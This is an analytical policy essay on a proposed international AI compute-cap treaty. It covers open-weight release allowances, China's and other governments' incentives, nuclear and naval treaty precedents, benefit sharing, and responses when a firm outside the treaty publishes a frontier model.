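An embargo on chips would stop laboratories from moving abroad only if nearly every country with large data centres joined the treaty. Joining means admitting inspectors and giving up the right to train large models, so those countries would want something in return. One proposal is to let countries that accept the cap on training keep the right to publish, download and adapt models trained below it. That would remove a strong objection for China, whose companies publish most of the leading open models. It would give most other countries little reason to join, because a government that refuses to sign can download the same files.

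### What China gains from publishing weights

Chinese developers publish their models' weights partly because they are short of chips. A company that sells access to a model has to run it for every customer, whereas people who download the weights supply their own hardware. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies struggle to serve users and train their next models at the same time. According to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. The estimates that Gomes cites imply about 20 per cent, which is still a serious handicap.

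Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, because they can adapt their products to models that people already use. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight of them had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it came out.

A rule that allowed companies to host models but banned them from publishing weights would look even-handed, yet it would hurt China more than the United States, because a hosted service would be a weaker substitute for Chinese companies. A product director at Zhipu told an interviewer that the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its paid online service.

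The Chinese government also gains influence. Webster points out that foreign developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen may send business to Chinese cloud companies and think better of China. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), all are in the Global South, and they include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) suspects the programme could be very modest. At 1,000 places a year, each of some 150 developing countries would get about seven.

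Xi made that promise on 17 July, in his most detailed speech on AI so far. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and some observers took this line as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees. Xi next said that AI must be secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for constant improvement of measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Sheehan thinks the line only restated existing policy, and would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were completely committed.

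Officials' actions shortly before and since support this more cautious reading. Earlier in July, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank. On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the proposal as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models.

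The October draft is gentler than that title suggests. Developers who publish restricted AI technology would get a licence automatically, more or less on filing the form, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). But a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would need an ordinary licence. A compute treaty should apply the stricter rule to publication, which gives the weights to everyone rather than to one customer.

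The interim rules don't fit open releases well either. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires exporters who register a transfer to identify the foreign recipient, which a developer can't do when posting a file for anyone to download.

Chinese negotiators might nevertheless find a release limit familiar. The October draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. In May, at a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a scheme with three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open models, submit frontier ones for a security assessment, and in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Cheung and Wang believe Beijing is moving towards a similar scheme, though they found the idea only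 among scholars and in state media. Beijing would find it harder to let American inspectors help decide which tier a Chinese model belongs in.

### What other governments want from open models

Governments without a frontier laboratory use open models to build their own. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 50 projects building large language models, 40 disclose their approach, and 23 of those 40 build at least partly on somebody else's open weights. Singapore's national programme, for example, based a recent model on Qwen.

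Many of these governments are trying to avoid being cut off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that controlling AI within one's own borders has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority. The American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 strengthened that concern. Fortune (2026) warned that similar controls on OpenAI or Google could lock foreign organisations out of the best American models altogether. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models afterwards, at least on the margin.

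Sharma lists Malaysia among the countries that describe Chinese open models as "something you can control". In 2025 the Malaysian government announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Having a copy of the weights did not make the project independent of foreign governments.

Sharma argues that such countries come to depend on the next release and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that go with it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) similarly warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. A low compute cap would ease part of this problem, because the copy that a ministry had already saved would stay close to the best public model for years. The treaty's supporters could emphasize this advantage more to governments that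 worry about dependence.

The treaty would also make it harder for smaller countries to bargain by playing suppliers off against each other, as they do now. Ethiopia borrowed $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit in 2006 to have the Chinese company ZTE build its telephone network, and later recovered some bargaining power by splitting the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Southeast Asian projects likewise deliberately mix American and Chinese models. If Washington and Beijing agreed to sell chips only to parties, a country that disliked one supplier's terms could no longer turn to the other. That would increase the pressure to join, but it would also make the treaty look like a cartel. In his July speech Xi himself objected to "placing one country's security over that of others".

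### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which almost every state has joined, is the best-known bargain of this type. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge for that purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

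Cullen O'Keefe applied the idea to AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting either commitment, partly through export controls on chips. A release allowance would add another benefit, a written right to publish and use models below the cap.

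Article IV probably explains only part of the treaty's membership. Many countries joined because their neighbours were giving up nuclear weapons too, or because a superpower pressed them. A government that did sign for the reward might still comply very little. North Korea joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union offered it power reactors, but it had no inspection agreement in force until 1992, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

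The wording of the right also caused disputes, because Article IV doesn't mention uranium enrichment, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for bombs. Iran maintained that the right included enrichment, and governments argued about this for more than two decades. A compute treaty would risk a similar dispute if it promised the "peaceful use" of permitted models without specifying whether and how much a party may post-train them, and whether it may publish the result.

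Countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sometimes received its benefits anyway. India never joined, and made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed in 1992 to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognized nuclear powers and to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In 2008 the group exempted India from this rule. A country with a large enough market for AI chips might reasonably expect similar treatment.

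Researchers disagree about whether peaceful nuclear assistance encouraged proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving it were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Even if Miller is right, his finding is less reassuring for AI, because a downloaded model may need only some post-training to become dangerous, whereas someone with fuel for a power reactor must still enrich it much further, or extract plutonium after using it, to make a bomb.

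### Why a public file can't be a reward

Reactors and fuel differ from weights in another way, which matters more for the bargain: a supplier can refuse to deliver them. Suppose a government compares joining the treaty with staying outside. Let B be the value to it of models that anyone can download, W the value of benefits that only parties receive, C the cost of joining, and P the cost of any penalties for staying out. Joining gives it B + W − C, and staying out gives it B − P. It gains by joining only if

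W + P > C

The government gets the published models whether or not it joins, so their benefit, B, doesn't affect its decision. A more generous release rule increases B but leaves the decision unchanged. Economists call such a good non-excludable. The treaty's main benefit is also non-excludable, since preventing a catastrophe would protect outsiders as well as parties.

Permission to release weaker models can still make joining more attractive. Under Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession, a country that signed would have to delete DeepSeek-V3 while its neighbours outside the treaty kept it. Dropping that ban would remove a reason to stay out. Letting Mistral continue publishing smaller models would likewise remove a reason for France to stay out.

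China's decision is different again because there would be no treaty without China, while most countries can expect one to exist whether or not they sign. China would be choosing between a cap on everyone's training and no cap at all, so it can't stay out and still enjoy the treaty's protection. Permission to release weaker models could decide whether China joins if the cost to its open-weight companies were the main obstacle.

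WAICO already has trouble reserving its main benefit for members. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another institution that China set up to attract developing countries. The bank can decide who gets a loan, but WAICO's main attraction is access to Chinese models, which China has already given to members and non-members alike. The October draft seems to offer a remedy. Xie and Huang report that members would get extra help with the technology exports they need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making, which China can withhold from everyone else.

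Developers could try to use licences to stop their models being used in countries outside the treaty. Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3, and a treaty could require similar terms that forbid use in non-member countries. International cloud companies would probably comply, but a government running its own copy would have little reason to.

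#### How much is the permission worth?

Under a cap as low as the MIRI draft's, the right to publish new models would have little value at first, because better ones are already public. A training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would use about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers would need about 19 months to match Kimi K2.5 within the cap. If a research ban slowed that improvement to 1.2 times a year, they would need almost ten years. Matching the newer Kimi K3 would take longer.

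The right to keep using and adapting existing models is worth more to most governments than permission to release weaker ones. The draft's post-training limit is well above what is needed to teach a public model a national language or the details of a country's tax law. A ministry might still want that right in writing, because the treaty body could tighten the limit with little warning.

Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the right to publish model weights would be very valuable, because lawful new models could be far better than any now public. But a government cheating on the treaty with a small hidden cluster would gain just as much from downloading them. Any change that makes this permission more attractive would therefore also make it more dangerous.

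### What the parties could withhold

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to share the gains from AI: providing resources such as computing power, giving access to AI systems, and transferring money. A compute treaty could use all three and also offer states help with adapting models and a role in decisions.

| Benefit | Can the parties withhold it? | Main drawback as an inducement |
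|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | Outsiders get them too |
| Chips | Yes, until delivery | A recipient could leave the treaty and keep them |
| Hosted access to stronger models | Yes, at any time | The recipient still fears being cut off |
| Help with adapting models | Yes, but not what people have already learned | The same skills help a cheat |
| A say in reviews | Yes | More governments see sensitive tests |
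| Money | Yes | Rich states don't need it |

#### Chips

The MIRI draft relies mainly on its embargo on chips for non-parties, which gives a country that wants to replace its ageing AI hardware a strong reason to join. This increases P in the inequality above, because an outsider loses something it could previously buy. The embargo is a much weaker incentive for a poor country that couldn't afford many chips anyway.

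Donated chips would reward states for joining. Giving 1,000 H100-equivalents to each of 50 countries would cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, excluding buildings and electricity, and would use about 0.3 per cent of the world's AI chips. Each cluster could run about sixty copies of a trillion-weight model, which might cover a small government's needs. The clusters would have to be declared, and inspectors would have to check that the owners used them for inference.

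A recipient that expelled the inspectors could train a model up to the MIRI cap in 12 days, but would need more than three years to train one with 10^26 FLOP. The risk from any single recipient is therefore moderate, as long as nobody publishes a stronger model for it to start from. The parties could also deliver the chips in instalments, and a country would need to stay in good standing to replace chips that wore out. North Korea's suppliers would have had much less leverage once its reactors were finished.

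#### Hosted access

Access to stronger models could be an attractive reward for joining. According to Fortune, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, Project Glasswing, eventually gave access to Mythos to institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea. A treaty could offer all parties similar access to closed legacy models and to any models trained under an exemption, while keeping the weights in monitored facilities.

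A benefit that the parties can withdraw at any moment helps them enforce the treaty, but it is less likely to persuade a government whose main fear is losing access. Negotiators would remember the June order. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem, and their solution is worth copying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that have accepted inspections and whose normal supply has failed for political or other exceptional reasons.

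An AI version could be a few data centres, run by the treaty body in different regions, that would keep serving any party the Council had not found in violation. The Council's need for consensus would help, because neither the United States nor China could cut off a third country alone. But the owners of the best models would have to place copies outside their governments' reach, and Washington and Beijing would have to give up the power to order a shutdown. They might accept this for models several months behind the best, but probably not for the strongest.

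#### Help and a voice

Many governments already build on open models, and help adapting those models would suit them. The parties could pay engineers to work with a ministry on local-language data, safety tests and post-training within the permitted limit. They could later end the funding and recall the engineers, though they couldn't take back what people had learned. The engineers would also notice if their hosts tried to build something forbidden, but hosts who saw them as spies would keep them away from anything sensitive.

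Giving smaller states a voice in the treaty body would cost less money but require the United States and China to share more power. The treaty's Council would start with two members, while the IAEA's board has 35, drawn from every region. Smaller states could take seats on the panel that hears appeals, contribute tests in their own languages, and demand written reasons when reviewers block a release. None of this requires access to the weights. These measures would not satisfy governments that object to the American and Chinese vetoes, which are probably needed to get the two countries to join.

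### How generous should the allowance be?

A strict release rule might keep some countries out of the treaty, while a generous one would give anyone who cheats a better model to build on. The damage in either case depends largely on access to chips.

If the parties allowed the release of models trained with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24, a download could save the owner of the hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents about 117 days of training instead of 12. If they allowed 10^26, it could save more than three years. If a strict rule drove away a country with 10,000 chips, that country could train a model with 10^26 FLOP outside the treaty in about 117 days and publish it for everyone. Losing that country would be worse than allowing releases up to 10^25 FLOP, but no better than allowing them up to 10^26, because the cluster's owner could download an equally capable model either way.

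A country with 300 chips would need more than a year to train a model with even 10^25 FLOP. Its signature would add to the treaty's legitimacy, but the parties should not loosen the release rule worldwide to get it. They can send chips, money or engineers to that country alone, whereas a looser release limit would benefit every country, including any that is cheating.

A concession on release would make most sense for a country that has both many chips and a company that publishes models, and China is the obvious case. Even with China, negotiators should find out whether the limits on open weights are what keeps it from joining. If its main worry is having too few chips to serve its companies' customers, China might value a guaranteed supply of monitored inference chips more than a higher release limit, and inspectors could at least see where the chips went. The United States would have to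 reverse its current export policy to offer them.

Any allowance would also be hard to reduce later. The parties would have to keep lowering a release threshold based on compute, and countries that had joined for the right to publish would see each reduction as a broken promise, much as Iran saw demands to stop enriching uranium. The treaty could limit these disputes by guaranteeing that parties may keep using any model that had lawfully become public, which would concede little because nobody can recall the files. It should be explicit in the text, before anyone signs, that this guarantee does not cover the threshold for new releases.

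## What could the parties do when a firm outside the treaty releases a frontier model?

Some countries may refuse to join no matter what the parties offer, and a firm in one of them could train a model above the cap and publish it. The firm's government wouldn't violate the treaty by allowing this, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The parties could do a lot to prevent the release, especially while the firm still needs chips. After the release, they could punish the firm and slow its next model, but people who had downloaded the published model could keep it.

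### Why would a firm outside the treaty publish?

The firm would most likely release the model to win customers. Chinese open models were gaining users abroad by July 2026, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). American companies choose them because they are cheaper than American models and about as good, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). A treaty would strengthen this motive, since firms in member countries couldn't lawfully build a competing model. The embargo on chips would also push the firm to publish the model's weights instead of selling access, as the chip shortage has pushed Chinese developers to do.

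The firm's government might encourage a release. It would gain prestige by showing that the United States and China could not prevent the release, and it would narrow any lead those two countries kept through closed legacy models and exempted projects. But a government that wanted a military advantage would prefer to keep the model secret.

The government could gain more by threatening to publish the model's weights than by publishing them. It might offer to withhold them in return for chips or a seat on the treaty's Council. The threat works only while the weights are secret, which gives the government a reason to wait. However, if the parties agreed to such a deal, other countries would have a reason to train a model and make the same threat.

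The MIRI draft lets parties attack data centres to prevent the development of superintelligence. A firm that expected an attack might release its weights early so that its work would survive.

### Why is one release enough?

Suppose five firms outside the treaty could each train such a model, and each has a one in ten chance of publishing it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes within a year is

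1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Suppose there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of five firms outside the treaty will release a frontier model within three years. If the parties persuaded four of the five firms' governments to join, the chance would still be 27 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a treaty that nearly every government has joined can still fail to prevent such a release.

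An exception does more harm to a cap on training compute than to a nuclear treaty. North Korea's bomb test added one country to those with nuclear weapons, but a firm that publishes the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP saves every government with a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents about three years of training.

### What could the parties do at each stage?

The table follows a firm that has 10,000 H100-equivalents and trains a model with 10^26 FLOP:

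| Stage | Time it takes | What the parties could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | Years | Refuse sales, offer membership |
| Training the model | About 117 days | Find the data centre, negotiate, impose sanctions, sabotage the run |
| Selling access before publishing | About two weeks | Test the model, warn defenders, pay for a delay |
| Publishing the weights | Hours | Remove copies from hosting sites, ban official use |
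| Preparing the next model | Months or years | Cut off supplies, revise the cap |

The two weeks is roughly the gap Moonshot left for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a firm that feared interference might publish on the first day.

#### Before the release

Denying the firm chips takes effect earliest and is probably the most effective response. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI draft, would extend the embargo on AI chips to unauthorised sales of other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better. These include the processors in most phones and laptops, so the treaty body would have to authorise a great deal of ordinary trade.

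A firm without chips might rent them. A compute treaty would need a much lower limit on remote access than the American rule of November 2026, since the roughly 760 H100s that rule allows could train a model up to the MIRI cap in about 15 days. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. According to Morrison Foerster, officials feared buyers there would divert the chips. The treaty's parties would have the same worry about any member that traded heavily with a non-party.

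Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of finding a data centre with 10,000 chips during the four months of training. The draft encourages parties to look for dangerous AI work in non-party countries but doesn't oblige them to. Scher and colleagues expect states to look anyway for their own safety. That seems right, but an agency might keep its findings secret to protect its sources. The treaty could require parties to pass on a warning without the evidence behind it.

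While the model is still private, the parties can offer the firm's government better terms for joining the treaty, or pay the firm to delay. They can also ask to test the model, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Defenders would then learn what to prepare for, even if the firm went ahead with the release.

#### After the release

Bans on hosting and use would inconvenience businesses more than governments. Sanctions on the developer would come too late to affect the published model and would work mainly as a warning to others. Defenders would have no head start on attackers.

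### How did the United States respond to Chinese open models?

The American dispute over Chinese models in 2026 is the nearest real test of these measures, but the match is loose because no treaty was in force and China is far more powerful than most countries likely to stay outside one.

Officials had tried to restrict the models before. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, describes four ideas from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Security officials considered issuing warnings about the laboratories. The White House considered letting American companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks. Commerce also drafted a rule based on its powers over supply chains, but officials who worried about innovation stopped it.

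The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort, and the departure of a White House adviser who had favoured open markets helped. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were again weighing procurement restrictions, security warnings and regulatory pressure rather than an outright ban. The Treasury Secretary also publicly threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

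The US government was reluctant to add Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. As of mid-June, the Commerce Department had added no one to the list since the previous October. A researcher quoted in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) called this the longest gap in more than a decade.

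By December the government had adopted narrower measures. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, and the order became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The same month, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Those sanctions were for alleged theft, not for publishing weights. The licence rule for data centres followed in November.

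| Measure | Position in 2026 | Effect on copies already downloaded | Effect on the developer's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Approved for DeepSeek, held back as of June | None | Less American hardware and software |
| Liability for companies using Chinese models | Considered in 2025 | Less business use in the United States | Slightly less income |
| Removal from federal agencies | Adopted | Less official use | Almost none |
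| Sanctions over trade secrets | Adopted | None | Little, unless the developer relied on stolen secrets |
| Licences for rented chips | Adopted | None | Slower training |

An Entity List designation seems unlikely to block American access to open weights, although ChinaTechNews.com's article states that it would effectively block access to the laboratories' technology. The list restricts what Americans may send to a company, and someone who downloads a file sends the company nothing of value. A designation might still deter hosting businesses that need a contract with the developer.

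The order for federal agencies to remove DeepSeek doesn't cover private use, but even so it will be hard to carry out. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that agencies will struggle to trace DeepSeek inside other companies' products. Cursor's customers had a similar problem with Composer 2, which outsiders had to trace to a Kimi model. A ban covering everyone would be even harder to enforce, and Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, suggests that downloadable weights could make it nearly impossible.

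The threats don't seem to have deterred Moonshot, which published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. But the threats were mild, and the company may have expected Washington to hold back again. This record fits Khawam's view that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Of the measures adopted, only the limit on rented chips is likely to affect how good the next Chinese model is.

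China objected to all of them. Its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" by banning the models from federal agencies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. In November it threatened countermeasures over the chip rule (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). Treaty members could be reluctant to offend a non-party that bought their exports or supplied their minerals. They would be more likely to act if they agreed on the first few penalties before knowing which country would face them.

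### What does the MIRI draft say about non-parties?

Article I would let only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. It can't bind a non-party, so in practice parties would apply it by refusing to supply these chips to non-parties.

Article XII goes much further and allows any party to take protective actions against superintelligence projects in non-parties as well as in member states, including projects that are only about to start. Except in an emergency, the party should first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre.

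Under the article, these actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the party taking them must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

The Council has strangely little control over attacks. A party needs the Council's consensus to inspect a suspicious building, but can bomb the same building on its own judgment. The United States and China could each block any finding that it had acted wrongly. It would be safer to require the Council's approval before an attack, except in an emergency.

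Publishing a model also probably would not trigger Article XII, which concerns developing or deploying superintelligence. A party could more easily justify acting against the training run, especially under the earlier version of the draft, which presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Even if it were justified, an attack after publication could only prevent the next model.

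### Are protective actions lawful or wise?

A non-party could reasonably object that two rival powers had written rules for it and threatened to enforce them with bombs. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so no country can treat it as a purely domestic matter. Their argument is good if the danger is as great as they believe. But a government that shared their belief would probably have joined the treaty, and one that doesn't will see enforcement as an attack on its industry. China's reaction to losing some American government customers suggests how such a government would respond to a much harsher measure.

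The legal case for using force against a non-party is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to imminent attacks. It would be very hard to count a company's training of a model that might contribute to superintelligence some years later as either an actual or an imminent attack. Parties can promise not to complain about attacks on one another, but they can't give up a non-party's rights.

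The Security Council can lawfully authorise force against any UN member. If the United States and China agreed, neither would veto a resolution, but Russia, Britain or France still could. The draft lists an appeal to the Council only as one of several steps before force. A treaty that required this appeal except in emergencies would be easier to defend.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They say that precedents show such measures are possible, not that they work. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a less encouraging example. The Security Council condemned it unanimously, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme.

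They respond to the fear of escalation by arguing that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so the treaty should spell out when states may act. Clear terms could deter a firm's government and stop others from mistaking a limited strike for an invasion. This argument is fairly persuasive when the non-party is a small country without allies, but much less so when it has nuclear weapons, because its leaders would have to decide within minutes whether to believe the attacker's public statement.

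### Should the parties keep the cap, raise it or withdraw?

After a release, some governments will say that the cap has failed. The parties will have three main choices, and the draft treaty prepares them poorly for all three. Its review conferences meet only every three years, and the Director-General's emergency changes to the thresholds expire after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

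#### Keeping the cap

The parties can keep the cap without immediately falling behind, because they can download the published model too. They fall behind only if the firm makes a better model and doesn't release it.

The parties would probably have time to see the firm's next model coming. A firm with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 3.2 years to train a successor with 10^27 FLOP. A country with a million of them could do the same training run in 12 days, not counting breakdowns and preparation, and the United States has several times that many. The parties could therefore wait a while and still overtake the firm if they had to.

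This margin would shrink if the firm's methods improved while the parties obeyed a research ban. If those methods improved threefold each year, then after two years the firm could match that 10^27 FLOP model with a run of about 130 days. The margin also depends on the embargo holding, since new chips would shorten the run further.

A rule agreed in advance could make this choice much more stable. It might leave the cap unchanged for a set period, start penalties against the firm automatically, and guarantee that parties may run the published model in monitored data centres unless tests find it too dangerous. The treaty body could test the model during that period without needing anyone's permission. A rule that made only the parties give up the model would make the choice less stable, because governments would resent being worse off than the country that refused to sign.

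#### Raising the cap

Raising the cap to the level of the published model would achieve little, since the parties could already download that model. It would, however, let them train a model they trusted enough to use in sensitive systems. Raising the cap further would let them train more capable models than the published one, but it would also restart the competition that the treaty was meant to stop.

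Naval treaties offer a precedent for raising a limit because of an outsider. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the talks, so the treaty included "escalator" clauses that let the parties exceed these limits if a non-party did. They raised the gun limit to 16 inches in 1937. The following year, after Japan refused to reveal its plans, they raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was secretly building ships of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

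The escalator clause let the three countries respond together without abandoning every limit, though war ended the arrangement in 1939. It did nothing to restrain Japan, and the new limits were based on poor intelligence. A compute treaty could copy the clause with a stricter trigger. The parties would raise the cap only if the treaty body found that a non-party could soon train a substantially better model, and the increase would be limited and temporary.

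Raising the cap automatically after every such release would be a mistake. Any party that wanted a higher cap could secretly help a foreign firm publish a model, then lawfully train its own models up to the new limit. Other non-parties would also learn that they could get the cap raised by releasing models, without joining the treaty.

#### Withdrawing

The draft lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", and a powerful foreign model might count as such an event. The party must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face protective actions after leaving.

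These terms should discourage a small state from leaving. A superpower that wanted to resume training would be more likely to expel the inspectors without notice than to destroy its own chips first. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, noting that sanctions didn't stop North Korea. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either could make a sudden exit pointless, but a government might also be tempted to shut down its rival's chips during an unrelated crisis.

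The treaty could also allow a temporary suspension, in which a superpower that faced a proven threat could exceed the cap for a few months, in declared data centres, with inspectors from the other side still present. Its rival would then claim the same right, so the treaty would have to specify how much training each could do and when both had to stop. A suspension would put both sides' restraint at risk, but the inspectors would still know where the chips were.
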